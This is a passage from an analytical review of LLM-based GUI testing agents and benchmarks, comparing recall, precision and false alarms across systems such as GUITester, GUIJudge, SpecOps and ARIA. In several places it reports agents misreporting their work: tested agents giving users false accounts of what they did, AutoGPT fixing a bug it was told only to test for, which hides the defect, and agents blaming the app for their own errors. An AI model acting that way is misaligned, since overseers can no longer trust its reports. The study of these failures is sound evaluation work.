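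Every task in GUITestBench leads to a defect, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms on sound software. In a single attempt, GUITester reported only wrong defects in about 47% of tasks. If it reported wrong defects at the same rate on defect-free tasks, and one task in ten contained a defect, its precision would be around 6%. This is only an illustration, but it shows why GUITester's 38% precision on this benchmark does not make it four times as precise as GERALLT, whose 9.7% came from ordinary use of a program that people had already tested.

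GUITester did best on navigation defects, where recall over three attempts rose from 16% to 70%. Checking after every action suits these defects because the wrong page appears immediately. GUITester's recall was 44% on single-action defects, compared with 20% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone, but only 19% on multi-action defects, compared with 15%. The breakdowns by number of actions and by type of task need some caution because they cannot describe the same set of runs. The first implies that GUITester's overall recall was about 34%, while in the second its recall lies between 28% and 31% for every type of task.

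The results on user-experience defects are close to zero, and most single agents found none. The published percentages fit a total of about 20 such tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B found roughly three of the defects over three attempts when run alone, and four as part of GUITester. With the other two Executors, GUITester found one or none. The design may be partly responsible, because when the Monitor returns DONE, the code discards the subtask's steps and keeps only a note that it succeeded. For example, if creating and saving a file both look fine but the directory later turns out to be empty, no screenshots of either step remain.

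### Separate roles or better models?

Gao and colleagues conclude that separating detection from attribution, together with active probing, improves defect discovery, but their main comparison also changes several other things. The single agent is one GUI model with 7 billion parameters. GUITester adds GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-Plus in two roles, click markers, retries and a plan with test intents. Neither the January preprint nor the version published in July's *Findings of ACL* includes an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time.

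The prompts differ too. Gao and colleagues told the single agents to examine each screen as a "test engineer" and gave them a list of common defect patterns based on the benchmark's own fault modes. This should have helped, but the prompt also told them not to interrupt the main task when they found a defect, which is close to the conflict of goals that GUITester is meant to remove.

The closest thing to a control is Mobile-Agent-V3, which also has separate modules for planning, acting and reflecting. Its single-attempt F1 with GUI-Owl-32B was 1.8%, below the 5.1% of GUI-Owl-32B alone. Dividing the work between agents therefore does not help by itself if they are all trying to finish the task. GUITester reached 13.6% with GUI-Owl-32B as its Executor, but the two systems differ in their models as well as their instructions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone scored higher than 13.6%, so good monitoring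 does not make up for a weak controller.

Results from GUITestScape suggest that the extra models could account for much of GUITester's gain. Working alone, Qwen3-VL-Plus had an F1 of 32.8% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B had 11.7%, a larger ratio than the one between GUITester and the single agent on GUITestBench. But on navigation defects, where GUITester improved most, Chen and colleagues found the two models nearly level, at about 37% and 38%. Qwen3-VL-Plus being a better tester in general therefore doesn't easily explain that part of the gain. The planning, the Monitor's check after every action or GPT-4o itself could explain it.

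Comparing task types shows roughly how much the planning contributes. Defect-oriented tasks already specify the triggering actions, so test intents should matter less there. GUITester raised recall from 23% to 31% on these tasks and from 14% to 28% on exploration tasks, so some of the improvement probably comes from reaching and triggering more defects rather than judging them better. But with UI-TARS-72B as the Executor, recall on defect-oriented tasks rose from 17% to 33%, so planning is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

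A fairer test would use one model for every role and compare separate Monitor and Reflector prompts with a single prompt that does both jobs, given the same plan and screenshots. Until someone runs this test, the split is a reasonable design with little direct evidence to support it.

### Slow pages, UFC and a dead button

When a click has no visible effect, marking its position helps rule out a missed click. Most of GUITester's known false alarms have causes other than missed clicks.

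In the property app Zillow, the Executor tapped "Read more" to open an article. The page took longer to load than the three seconds GUITester waits for a response. The Monitor returned CONTINUE the first time, but after another attempt also timed out, GUITester reported that the link was broken. The Executor had correctly written in its reasoning that the page was still loading and that it should wait. But the action list for UI-TARS has no "wait", so the Executor clicked somewhere instead. By the paper's definitions, the Reflector receives screens and actions but not the Executor's reasoning.

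Gao and colleagues point out that a longer wait would slow testing and could hide faults that appear only briefly. They suggest a variable wait, which would help with pages like Zillow's but would still need a time limit after which a page counts as broken.

Other false alarms occur because the Monitor lacks information. In the sports app ESPN, the Executor tapped "UFC" and reached a section on mixed martial arts (MMA). GUITester reported a navigation defect, but the page was correct because UFC is an MMA competition. Later in the same task, it reported that a page lacked article text, but the page was meant to show a video. The researchers count this as a false alarm too, although the screen displayed "Unable to Play Video". That message could indicate a fault in the app, a network problem or a restriction on the video, and the screenshot alone isn't enough to tell which.

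The paper's main success on a released app also comes from ESPN. During a search for football listings, the Executor tapped outside a "Connect or Cast" pop-up, which closed, and later tapped a "Learn More" button that did nothing. GUITester attributed the closed pop-up to the controller and the dead button to the app. The Reflector is designed to make this distinction, and it did so twice in one run. The printed explanation is less convincing. It mentions the absence of the streaming options needed for the subtask and "a potential navigation issue", while the researchers classify the defect as an unresponsive button. As with "Clear Completed", the alarm was correct, but a person had to turn it into a usable bug report.

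The paper shows four more finds in released apps. In the Harbor Freight shopping app, tapping one lamp opened the page for another, which is clearly a fault. In Pinterest, closing a report form also closed the menu behind it. GUITester judged that the menu should have stayed open, but it based this on the same general knowledge that failed on UFC, and Pinterest's designers may disagree. The researchers don't report any response from the developers or how many false alarms GUITester raised on these apps.

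### Testing the explanation

The Reflector chooses a cause by rereading a run that has already failed. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiagEval* that one failed run often cannot identify the cause, because it rules out only the path the agent took. They studied GUI agents that check whether generated web applications work, and found that many blamed the software for their own mistakes. On one benchmark, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash reported 300 failures, and in 114 of these the feature worked. On another, 132 of 205 reported failures were false alarms. GUI agents therefore do not always blame themselves, and one whose job is to pass or fail a feature can easily blame the software by mistake.

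DiagEval gathers new evidence after a failure. A second model reads the run, picks a step to restart from and guesses what went wrong. Depending on the guess, the agent then tries a different action, looks for hidden parts of the page or repeats the attempt. Two rounds of this cut false alarms from 114 to 46 on one benchmark and from 132 to 50 on another, while rerunning the test twice removed only about 28% and 46% of them. However, DiagEval also wrongly cleared 26 of 186 real failures on the first benchmark and 11 of 73 on the second.

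GUITester could use such probes before reporting that a slow link is broken, but it could not adopt DiagEval's stopping rule. Hong and colleagues pass a feature as soon as any route reaches the goal, which makes sense for checking whether a user can complete the task. If "Clear Completed" does nothing but the user can still delete finished tasks one by one, that rule could pass the app despite the broken command, another case of goal-oriented masking.

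## GUITestScape: reaching, triggering and detecting known defects

GUITestScape, which Chen and colleagues released in May 2026, scores reaching, triggering and detecting a defect separately. Gao and colleagues had measured how many defects GUITester found, but not at which stage it missed the others. GUITestScape contains 508 known defects from 61 Android apps, compared with 26 defects from 12 apps in GUITestBench. The October 2026 version of the GUITestScape paper has results for 13 systems, some built on that year's frontier models.

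In these 13 systems, the same model operates the app and reports defects, so there is no separate monitor. An evaluator called GUIJudge reads and scores each finished run. In a further experiment, GUIJudge's defect checks served as monitors during the run. The evidence for GUIJudge as a scorer is much better than for its checks as monitors.

### Defects, scenarios and criteria

Chen and colleagues collected the defects from public issue trackers and bug reports. They divide display defects into rendering faults, such as garbled text or a broken icon, and layout faults, such as overlapping or misaligned elements. For interaction defects, they use the same three fault modes as Gao and colleagues: no response, wrong navigation and unexpected result. The published percentages are consistent with 264 display defects and 244 interaction defects, although the paper's text describes interaction defects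 as slightly more numerous.

Many defects appear only with certain data or settings. GUITestScape therefore defines 82 starting states, called scenarios, and restores the right one before every run so that each agent tests the same program. It also includes 384 tasks that approach the defects from different parts of the app, with varying amounts of guidance. Each scenario averages about six defects, so one mistake can make an agent miss several of them, and the 508 results are not fully independent.

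Each scenario also has a test basis. The paper shows why this is needed with the example of a feedback form that returns the user to the home screen after submission. This is an intended shortcut in one app but a navigation defect in another, where the user should stay on the page, even though the screenshots could look alike.

The test basis consists of criteria, each with a precondition, a trigger and the evidence to look for afterwards. It specifies the states a run must pass through but not the route between them. Chen and colleagues took the criteria from bug reports in which developers had described the expected behaviour. This makes the criteria trustworthy but limits them to bugs that somebody had already found.

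### One defect, three scores

One of the defects is in a to-do app. The user opens the search field, types "Exercise" and taps the search key. The list should shrink to the matching tasks, but every task stays on it.

An agent reaches this defect when it gets to the search field, and triggers it by entering the word and tapping the search key. It detects the defect if it reports that the search did not filter the list. An agent could instead get lost in the settings and never reach the defect, or type the word and leave without triggering it. It could also trigger the defect but fail to report it, and scroll through the full list to look for "Exercise" by hand.

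Scoring only the final report would make these three failures look the same. But a better monitor could help only the agent that saw the unfiltered list and missed the fault, because in the other two cases the fault never occurred on screen.

Display defects need no trigger. In the results, they count as triggered as soon as the agent reaches them.

### Most of the loss comes after triggering

Chen and colleagues tested six general models, four models specialised in operating interfaces and three coding agents. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, runs a general model in a loop with tools and keeps a record of its work. These are the average recalls from one attempt:

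| | Reached | Triggered | Detected | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 93.72% | 85.72% | 51.36% | 60% |
| General models | 85.40% | 75.50% | 36.48% | 48% |
| Specialised GUI models | 48.88% | 40.27% | 4.18% | 10% |

The specialised models struggle at every stage, and they almost never report a defect even after triggering one. This fits the goal-oriented masking that Gao and colleagues described, though a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may also just be bad at recognising defects. The stronger systems usually reach the defect, but they fail to report between 40% and 52% of the defects they trigger.

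Claude Opus 5.5 detected 47.44% of the defects and GPT-6 Astra detected 45.27%. This difference is too small to rank them, and Astra's percentages are consistent with a total of 455 defects rather than 508. The best published result is 57.02%, for Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, followed by 54.53% for Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code's lead is also doubtful, because its recalls for the five fault modes average only about 54.5% when weighted by the number of defects in each.

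The coding agents' lead over general models partly reflects which models they run, since the general group includes older models that no coding agent in the study used. Comparing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with and without Claude Code keeps the model the same. Adding Claude Code hardly changed the triggering rate, from 80.36% to 82.28%, but raised the detection rate from 25.99% to 42.52%. This suggests that a good part of the model's original failure to detect defects came from how it checked what it saw.

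In two of the paper's three examples, Claude Opus 5.5 raised a false alarm when working alone but not in Claude Code. On one task, the model alone reported a display defect on a page that was still loading. In Claude Code, it waited, looked again and found the page in order. On another task, a misclick opened the wrong post, and the model alone reported a navigation defect. In Claude Code, it tried the click again and the navigation worked. GUITester raised the same kind of false alarm.

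In the third example, the agent had to install a game. Without Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 assumed that the installation had worked. Claude Code's tools led both Opus and DeepSeek to check the download list, but DeepSeek accepted an unrelated download as proof of success, while Opus noticed that it was the wrong game. Chen and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they illustrate the gain but don't show how much of it comes from each habit.

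Repeated attempts help only modestly. Claude Opus 5.5's recall rises from 47% to 55% with three attempts. For GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a specialised model, three attempts raise the F1 for triggering by 15.67 points but the F1 for detection by only 0.62, because the model encounters more defects but still fails to detect them. Some of the other three-attempt figures are unreliable. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B appears to detect 58% of the navigation defects while triggering only 51%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same defects.

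Yao and colleagues found a similar loss in web applications, where agents could use the browser and read the source code. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the feature with the bug, but 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour. The drop includes both failures to trigger the bug and failures to recognise it. For example, Grok 4.6 did not trigger the bug in a program called Answer because it accepted and reverted answers but never opened a question through its short link, where the bug was.

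Grok 4.6 had the highest score, finding and fixing the target bug in 59.0% of Yao and colleagues' tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 56.5%. Finding the bugs was harder than fixing them. Five agents that had fixed between 35% and 51.5% of the bugs unaided each fixed about 96% when the researchers described the bug to them.

### Layout faults and results that span several screens

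Chen and colleagues report recall for each fault mode, and the percentages can be turned back into counts. For Claude Opus 5.5 working alone, they are:

| Fault mode | Defects | Triggered | Detected | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering | 92 | 84 | 47 | 56% |
| Layout | 172 | 159 | 75 | 47% |
| Wrong navigation | 61 | 44 | 33 | 75% |
| No response | 75 | 51 | 37 | 73% |
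| Unexpected result | 108 | 80 | 49 | 61% |
| All | 508 | 418 | 241 | 58% |

Opus had triggered 177 of the 267 defects it missed. Nearly half of the 177 were layout faults, which it missed more often than it reported.

Eleven of the 13 systems had a higher F1 on rendering faults than on layout faults. Layout faults are harder to detect because apps differ a good deal in what counts as a normal layout. In a music app, for example, two rows of the settings page have noticeably larger icons than the others, which pushes their text out of line, but everything still works and is readable. To report this fault, a model has to infer from the other rows what the designers intended. A rendering fault such as garbled text, like a list option in a recipe app that appears as a row of empty squares, is easier to detect because it is wrong in any app.

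An agent may also report only the most obvious defect on a page and move on, since scenarios often contain several. The paper does not separate defects that an agent overlooked from those it noticed but considered too minor to report.

Opus never triggered 28 of the 108 unexpected-result defects, more than for any other fault mode, and it failed to report 31 of the 80 it did trigger. To detect these defects, the agent often has to remember what it did earlier and check whether the effect appeared. In a stock-market app, for example, setting the news page to Chinese changes the language button from "EN" to "ZH" but leaves the headlines in English. A model that looks only at the button will conclude that the change worked. All 13 systems had a lower F1 on unexpected results than on wrong navigation, which is usually visible in the screens just before and after one click.

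### How GUIJudge scores a run

All these results depend on GUIJudge, which had to decide for each run whether the agent had reached, triggered and detected the defect. It receives the complete run, the agent's defect report, the task and the scenario's test basis, and works in four steps:

1. It picks the criterion that applies to the task and the run.
2. A retriever looks through the screens for the criterion's precondition, then for its trigger, then for the evidence. The matching stretch of the run goes on to the next step. The retriever's prompt tells it only to match page states and not to judge whether anything is wrong.
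3. A verifier checks that stretch for a defect. The display verifier looks at individual screens, and the interaction verifier looks at each action with the screens before and after it and the earlier history.
4. GUIJudge compares the confirmed defect with the agent's report. The agent gets credit only if its report names a matching step and fault.

The last step is stricter than GUITestBench's check, which did not require the report to describe the right fault. The interaction verifier also receives a field called "hit", which records whether the action landed on its target. GERALLT's monitor had no such information. The verifier's prompt warns against treating an agent's mistakes as app defects, but if the field is wrong, the verifier may still report a missed click as an app defect.

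To test GUIJudge, two people with Android testing experience independently labelled runs without seeing its verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The paper does not state how many runs they labelled, but the percentages fit 202, of which they labelled 104 as containing a correct detection. GUIJudge credited 101 of these, a recall of 97.12%. Its F1 of 93.95% implies that it also credited 10 of the other 98 runs.

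GUIJudge's implied kappa against the final labels is about 0.87, close to the kappa of 0.90 between the two people before their discussion. However, eight of its ten undeserved credits concern display defects, so the benchmark's detection rates for those defects may be somewhat too high. According to the paper, GUIJudge sometimes mistakes a valid compact layout for misalignment.

Two ablations show what the retriever and the separate verifiers add. The counts of undeserved credits follow from the published F1 scores:

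| Version | Correct detections credited (of 104) | Recall | Undeserved credits (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GUIJudge | 101 | 97.12% | 10 |
| One general verifier | 84 | 80.77% | 5 |
| No retrieval | 80 | 76.92% | About 32 |

Removing retrieval makes GUIJudge worse in both respects. Recall falls most for unexpected results, where the relevant screens may be far apart, and least for unresponsive controls, where a single step usually contains all the evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding the right part of the run is essential. But the retriever also selects the criterion, so some of the drop may come from losing that statement of correct behaviour.

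Separate verifiers credit 17 more correct detections than the general verifier but also five more incorrect ones, so recall alone overstates their advantage. The tradeoff is still good for a benchmark, because the general verifier would have undercounted the agents' successes by about a sixth.

GUIJudge runs on Claude Opus 4.6 by default but does not depend on it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or a local 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, recall stayed between 87.50% and 92.31%. Three models that judged runs without GUIJudge's pipeline credited only 54% to 67% of the correct detections.

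GUIJudge is given the criterion, so it might accept any report that resembles the known defect. The researchers checked for this by removing the part of the run that showed the defect while keeping the task, the test basis and the agent's report. GUIJudge then credited no detections. This shows that it did not accept reports on their wording alone, but the published algorithm makes the result almost automatic. If the retriever finds no matching part of the run, the algorithm skips the verifiers and the verdict stays negative. A more informative test would replay the same steps in a repaired version of the app, attach the original defect report, and check whether GUIJudge still credited a detection.

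Chen and colleagues call GUIJudge an "open-set" evaluator, meaning that it can go beyond a fixed list of defects. The algorithm only partly supports this. It can accept different descriptions of a defect and different routes to it, but it checks for violations of criteria derived from known bugs. An agent that finds a defect outside those criteria will presumably get no credit for it.

### The verifiers as monitors

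The 97.12% measures how well GUIJudge recognises that an agent has found a defect. A monitor's job is harder because it must find the defect without an agent's report to confirm, and usually without a criterion that points to the right screens.

Chen and colleagues tried this by adding the display and interaction verifiers to three agents while they worked. The agents went on choosing the actions, and the verifiers helped decide whether something was wrong:

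| Controller | Triggered alone | Detected alone | Detected with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.92% | 7.48% | 57.02% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.14% | 36.42% | 61.27% |
| Seed-1.8 | 80.31% | 40.55% | 70.97% |

The verifiers did not receive the test basis. The paper's summary of each component's inputs lists only the task, the screens and the action history for this experiment, and the two verifiers' published prompts contain no criterion either. The gains therefore do not come from direct access to a description of correct behaviour, which the systems in the next section provide.

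Some of that knowledge probably reached the interaction verifier through the tasks, which it reads. The researchers wrote the tasks from the test basis, including the places where a result should be visible. For example, a task to switch the news page to Chinese implies that the headlines should be in Chinese afterwards. The prompts also describe the benchmark's five fault modes, so the verifiers knew which kinds of defect to expect.

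UI-TARS's reported detection rate of 57.02% looks too high. Working alone, it triggered 54.92% of the defects, counting display defects that it merely reached, and even a perfect monitor watching those runs could not have detected more than that. GUIJudge is unlikely to have undercounted the triggered defects, since it recognised all of them in the labelled runs.

The two figures probably come from different runs, different sets of defects or different standards. People scored the runs that used verifiers, while GUIJudge scored the runs that didn't. None of the three recalls with verifiers corresponds to a whole number of defects out of 508, so they apparently come from another set of cases. The verifiers may also have led the agent to more defects by changing what it did next. Triggering rates for the assisted runs would settle this, but the paper does not report them. A rise from 7% to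 somewhere near half is far too large for these problems to explain, but the exact gain of 49.54 points isn't reliable.

Much of UI-TARS's improvement may come from adding a far stronger model to do the checking, which was Claude Opus 4.6 if the verifiers ran on GUIJudge's default. Chen and colleagues did not test the same model with a plain instruction to look for bugs, so the benefit of the specialised prompts is unknown.

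Seed-1.8's results are better evidence for a separate monitor, because it was already a capable tester and still gained 30 points. With the verifiers, its detection rate was 88% of its original triggering rate. The same ratio was only 58% for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the verifiers' default, when it had to operate the app and look for defects at the same time. The comparison is rough because the scoring differed, but it suggests that a model notices more when it only has to check.

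### False alarms on clean screens

The F1 scores imply that adding the verifiers raised precision as well as recall, with Seed-1.8's precision rising from 69% to 90%. However, every scenario contains known defects, usually several, and the paper does not report how often any system raises an alarm on a screen with nothing wrong. In a finished app, a monitor would see mostly such screens.

In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this for display faults. They gave models a single phone screenshot, with no design for comparison, and asked them to draw a box around every fault. Of the 2,765 screenshots in the main test, 607 had no faults. Each of the others had one, which the researchers had introduced by changing the page's code, so they knew exactly where it was.

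Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly reported faults on 62% of the clean screenshots from real products and 82% of the clean generated pages, while Gemini 4 Argon did so on 18% of each. But Opus found 49% of the real faults of the general kind, such as overlapping elements or missing images, and Argon found 38%.

Some supposedly clean pages contained faults. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found that 85 had the wrong label. Leaving these out changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, so label errors do not explain the difference between the models.

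Consistent but unusual designs caused even more trouble. In a separate test of text layout, Sun and colleagues sometimes applied the same wide spacing to every similar label on a page. Nothing was out of place relative to the rest of the page, but Argon flagged 56% of these pages and Opus 96%.

In GUITestScape, the implied precision of Claude Opus 5.5 was 79%, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. The prompts differ, since ScreenProof instructs the model to report every fault, while an agent busy with a task may report only the faults that stand out. The base rate of defects also matters, since most of the pages an agent visits in GUITestScape may contain a real defect.

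GUIJudge's display verifier works much more like the models in ScreenProof, because it examines screens one at a time. Its prompt requires anomalies to be "clear, describable, and locatable", which may reduce false alarms, but Chen and colleagues did not test the verifier on clean screens. A monitor that checked 20 clean screens would raise three or four false alarms at Argon's rate of 18%, and about 12 at Opus's rate on real screenshots.

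Training can lower the false-alarm rate. Sun and colleagues trained ProofJudge, a model with 9 billion parameters, on faulty and clean pages and kept its findings only when it was confident. It flagged 2% of the clean real screenshots and 9% of the clean generated pages, but found 59% of the general faults. It was worse than Argon at spotting a single element that broke the page's own style (25% against 41%). The low false-alarm rate carried over only partly to an older set of real Android screenshots, where ProofJudge flagged 25% of the normal ones, almost as many as Argon's 28%. Its overall accuracy on that set was 73%, against Argon's 84%.

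## Monitors that are told what should happen

A monitor with only general knowledge of software has to guess how a particular program should behave. GERALLT's monitor worked that way, and nine in ten of its reports were wrong. A tester can instead write down the expected result of each test and have the monitor compare it with what happened. *AUITestAgent* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that separates acting from checking. It carries out the actions in a written requirement, then checks the log against the outcomes the requirement names. It found 18 of 20 planted anomalies, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

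*SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has language models write the expectations too. The system tests five released AI agents through their own interfaces: ProxyAI, a commercial web service; TaxyAI, a browser extension; Self-Operating Computer, a desktop program; Open Interpreter, a command-line tool; and a chatbot that answers human-resources (HR) questions.

The software being tested is itself an agent, so its mistakes, such as ProxyAI emailing the wrong person, count as software defects. If SpecOps types its request into the wrong box, that is a controller error.

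### One test of an email agent

Each test starts from a feature the agent should have, such as replying to an email. A model called the Test Architect writes the starting state, the prompt for the tested agent and the expected behaviour. In the paper's example, David has emailed to ask for the quarterly projections. The prompt is "Reply to David's email from yesterday with 'Q3 projections'", and the expected behaviour is a reply to David that contains them.

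Another model, the Test Analyst, checks for gaps. The projections don't exist anywhere, so it adds a step to create them. Without that step, the tested agent could only have failed or made up the figures, and neither would have shown much about its ability to reply to emails. The Analyst also checks that the expected behaviour allows every valid route, since one agent may search for David's email while another scrolls to it.

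The Infrastructure Manager then writes David's email and sends it to a real Gmail account. The manager's only email tool sends new messages from a fixed domain and cannot backdate them. When the manager hits such a limit, it can revise the prompt and the expected behaviour to match. The prompt in the published example still refers to an email "from yesterday", which would mislead the tested agent if the message had arrived the same day as the request.

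The controller, called the Engineer, opens ProxyAI in a browser and types the prompt. Its typing tool checks that the text has appeared on the screen, so the Engineer can try again if it didn't select the input field. While ProxyAI works, SpecOps captures the screen every time it changes. These captures are often the only record of what a commercial agent did.

### Checking the mailbox independently

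SpecOps splits the monitor's job between an Investigator and a Judge. The Investigator inspects the environment directly whenever the tested agent should have changed something. In the example, it opens Gmail's sent folder and finds the reply in the thread with David's email. A monitor that only read ProxyAI's window would have to rely on ProxyAI's statement that it had sent the reply. Such checks can also expose the "Save" button that displays "Saved" without writing anything to disk.

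The Judge receives the Investigator's findings as text, along with the screen captures and the expected behaviour. It reports a bug if at least one of five conditions holds:

- The agent departs unreasonably from the expected behaviour.
- The agent gives the user a false account of what it did.
- The problem affects whether the task gets done.
- The problem affects the quality of the result.
- The user has to step in more than is reasonable.

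Before reaching a verdict, the Judge writes its own questions about the evidence, several for each kind of bug, and answers them. Ahmed and colleagues say these questions help bring out relevant details, but they did not test the Judge without them.

In the example, the Judge reports that ProxyAI signed the email "[your name]". The reply had gone to David and contained the projections, so it met the expected behaviour as written. The Judge presumably caught the placeholder through the condition about quality, which relies on general knowledge of what a finished email looks like. The written expectation specified what the reply had to contain and where to look for it, but the model still had to use its own judgement. People can get such details wrong too, as Ahmed and colleagues do when they give the missing name as David. David's email begins "Dear John", so the signature should have been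 John's.

Splitting the work between an Investigator and a Judge keeps the Judge from having to search and reason at the same time, but the Judge then depends on what the Investigator finds. If the Investigator looked in the wrong folder, the Judge could report an email as missing when it was there. About 4% of SpecOps's planned validation steps failed, and more than a third of those failures came in tests of Self-Operating Computer, where the Judge also missed the most bugs.

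### 164 bugs in 99 tests

SpecOps ran one test for each feature, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. It found 164 real bugs, missed 26 and raised 15 false alarms:

| Tested agent | Tests | Real bugs | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxyAI | 17 | 33 | 28 | 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Self-Operating Computer | 17 | 61 | 47 | 4 | 92% | 77% |
| TaxyAI | 16 | 60 | 53 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
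| Open Interpreter | 20 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 93% | 100% |
| HR chatbot | 29 | 23 | 23 | 6 | 79% | 100% |
| All | 99 | 190 | 164 | 15 | 92% | 86% |

A test took under eight minutes and cost about $0.73 on average, or roughly 44 cents for each real bug found.

Human annotators checked the bugs SpecOps reported and counted one as a false alarm if the behaviour was harmless or if SpecOps had caused the problem by setting up the test badly. They also reviewed the runs for bugs the Judge had missed.

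This procedure probably favours SpecOps somewhat. An annotator who has just read a plausible report may be inclined to agree with it, especially when the question is whether a problem affects "quality". Recall includes missed bugs only if the annotators noticed them. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed with one another, or whether the agents' developers accepted any of the bugs. A fault that appeared in several tests may have counted several times.

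The larger obstacle to comparing SpecOps with GERALLT is the base rate of bugs. The annotators found 190 bugs in 99 tests, or nearly two per test, and nearly four per test in TaxyAI. If SpecOps tested a mature program with 5 bugs in 99 tests, and its recall and number of false alarms stayed the same, it would report about 4 real bugs and 15 false ones. Its precision would fall from 92% to 22%.

Even then, a developer would have only about 19 reports to read from 99 tests, whereas GERALLT produced 72 from nine runs. SpecOps probably benefits from judging each test once, at the end, because a monitor that gives a verdict after every click has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Its model and independent checks also differ from GERALLT's, so the written expectation can't explain the whole difference.

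### Doing the task instead of testing it

Ahmed and colleagues compared SpecOps with two simpler testers. One was a script that a language model wrote in advance. The other was AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that plans and acts in a loop.

In one test, the task for Open Interpreter was to back up a folder called "projects". Open Interpreter looked in the user's home directory instead of the current one and returned a "not found" error. This was the bug that the testers should have reported. The script crashed on the error. AutoGPT had sent the right prompt, but it treated the error as a problem to solve and tried to make the backup itself. If it had succeeded, a later check would have found the backup in place and no sign of a bug. AutoGPT's instructions were to test, but it showed the goal-oriented masking that Gao and colleagues described.

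The scripts often made the opposite mistake and reported their own errors as bugs in the tested agent. They found 13 real bugs, missed 31 and raised 58 false alarms. Half of the false alarms came from tests in which the script never delivered its prompt. The scripts also left out 90 necessary validation steps, often because they relied on the tested agent's report instead of checking the environment. AutoGPT delivered its prompt in only 11% of tests and reported no bugs.

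SpecOps avoids this confusion by giving each model one job. After delivering the prompt, the Engineer only watches, and its instructions don't require the backup to exist. SpecOps also separates setup failures from bugs. In 20 simulated setup failures, such as a lost connection or a full disk, it retried and then gave up without reporting a bug.

However, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a written expectation helps. Both baselines received the same feature descriptions and documentation, and they mostly failed before there was anything to judge. AutoGPT also worked from written descriptions of screenshots because it could not read images. A more useful experiment would remove only the expected behaviour from SpecOps, or only the Investigator.

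### Treating every surprise as the controller's mistake

A written expectation can also keep the controller on course. *LLM-Guided Scenario-based GUI Testing* (Yu, Ling and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGen, which carries out everyday scenarios in Android apps, such as writing and sending an email. Its monitor, the Supervisor, runs on GPT-4V and works from only a brief description of the scenario.

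After each action, the Supervisor checks the screen to see whether the app is still loading, and if so, ScenGen waits. GUITester's fixed three-second limit led it to report a slow page as a broken link. Once the page is stable, the Supervisor compares the screens from before and after the action and decides whether the change was the one the scenario required. It then decides whether the scenario is complete. These checks use about two-thirds of the tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes) in an average run.

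If the change was wrong, ScenGen undoes it and considers three possible causes, all of them controller errors: the controller picked the right action but the wrong place on the screen, skipped a necessary earlier action, or chose the wrong action altogether. If a calculator app displayed a wrong sum, the Supervisor might well notice, but ScenGen would then treat this as a controller error and try again.

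ScenGen corrects clicks well. Its controller initially located the right element in 258 of 312 attempts, and ScenGen recovered from 47 of the 54 misses. It was worse at correcting decisions, fixing only 4 of 16 wrong ones. Eight of the other 12 were about when to stop, and no further check could catch those. Of 99 runs, 84 covered the scenario and ended properly, but another 7 ended as complete when they were not, so about 1 in 13 of ScenGen's "complete" verdicts was wrong.

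ScenGen also found 339 bugs, and developers confirmed or fixed 86% of them. All were crashes that another component detected from the app's runtime log, so they don't show whether the Supervisor can recognise a defect on screen. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the Supervisor rejected a correct step.

### One sentence per scenario

Car makers have large collections of written test cases that people still carry out by hand. *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) describes a system that runs such tests on a car's infotainment screen. For each scenario, the system receives one sentence that gives a menu path, an action and the expected result.

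ARIA's controller consists of several models that receive different information. The Executor receives the sentence and a screenshot and chooses the next action. It has no access to the screen's underlying element list, the internal specifications or the documentation, so that it behaves like a driver who has never used the system. The Translator has the element list and finds the item that the Executor has chosen to press. The Inspector checks a cropped picture of that item and can reject it before ARIA touches anything.

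The monitor, called the Evaluator, then compares the screens from before and after the action. It reports that the step was correct, the scenario is finished or something went wrong. It does not see the earlier conversation. Azevedo and colleagues also built a version with a single agent doing everything, which sometimes carried out an action correctly, misremembered what it had done and blamed the system for the result.

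Both versions ran 30 scenarios, 5 of which involved a real fault, on a physical test unit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the first pass, and Claude Opus 4.6 then repeated every scenario that had ended in a reported fault or an error.

| | One agent, first pass | ARIA, first pass | Either version, after the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults found | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| False alarms | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Sound scenarios passed | 7 | 9 | 15 |
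| No verdict | 0 | 8 | 2 |

On the first pass, ARIA raised far fewer false alarms than the single agent, partly because it gave no verdict on eight scenarios, two of which contained real faults. In the repeat with the stronger model, the two versions had identical totals, with a precision of 38.5%, so dividing the work helped only the weaker model. ARIA cost $4.64 per scenario, against $3.01 for the single agent.

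The perfect recall rests on only five faults. Three came from the climate controls, which the researchers had switched off on purpose, and they counted one of these as found although its runs sometimes ended in an error. The fourth was a language menu that offered no other language. The fifth was a black screen unrelated to the scenario under way, so the Evaluator could still notice a fault that the sentence did not anticipate.

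ARIA raised false alarms on 8 of 23 fault-free scenarios, which is too many for unattended use, and the researchers recommend it only as a supervised aid for nightly tests. They want to give the Evaluator more information about how the system should behave, since one sentence leaves most of each screen unexplained. That would help with only some of the eight, because a better description of the correct result doesn't help when the controller can't perform the action that produces it. The researchers attribute half of the false alarms to the models' mistakes, such as taking the wrong menu path, and the other half mostly to things ARIA could not do or see, such as a long press followed by a drag.

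### A third verdict for unreliable runs

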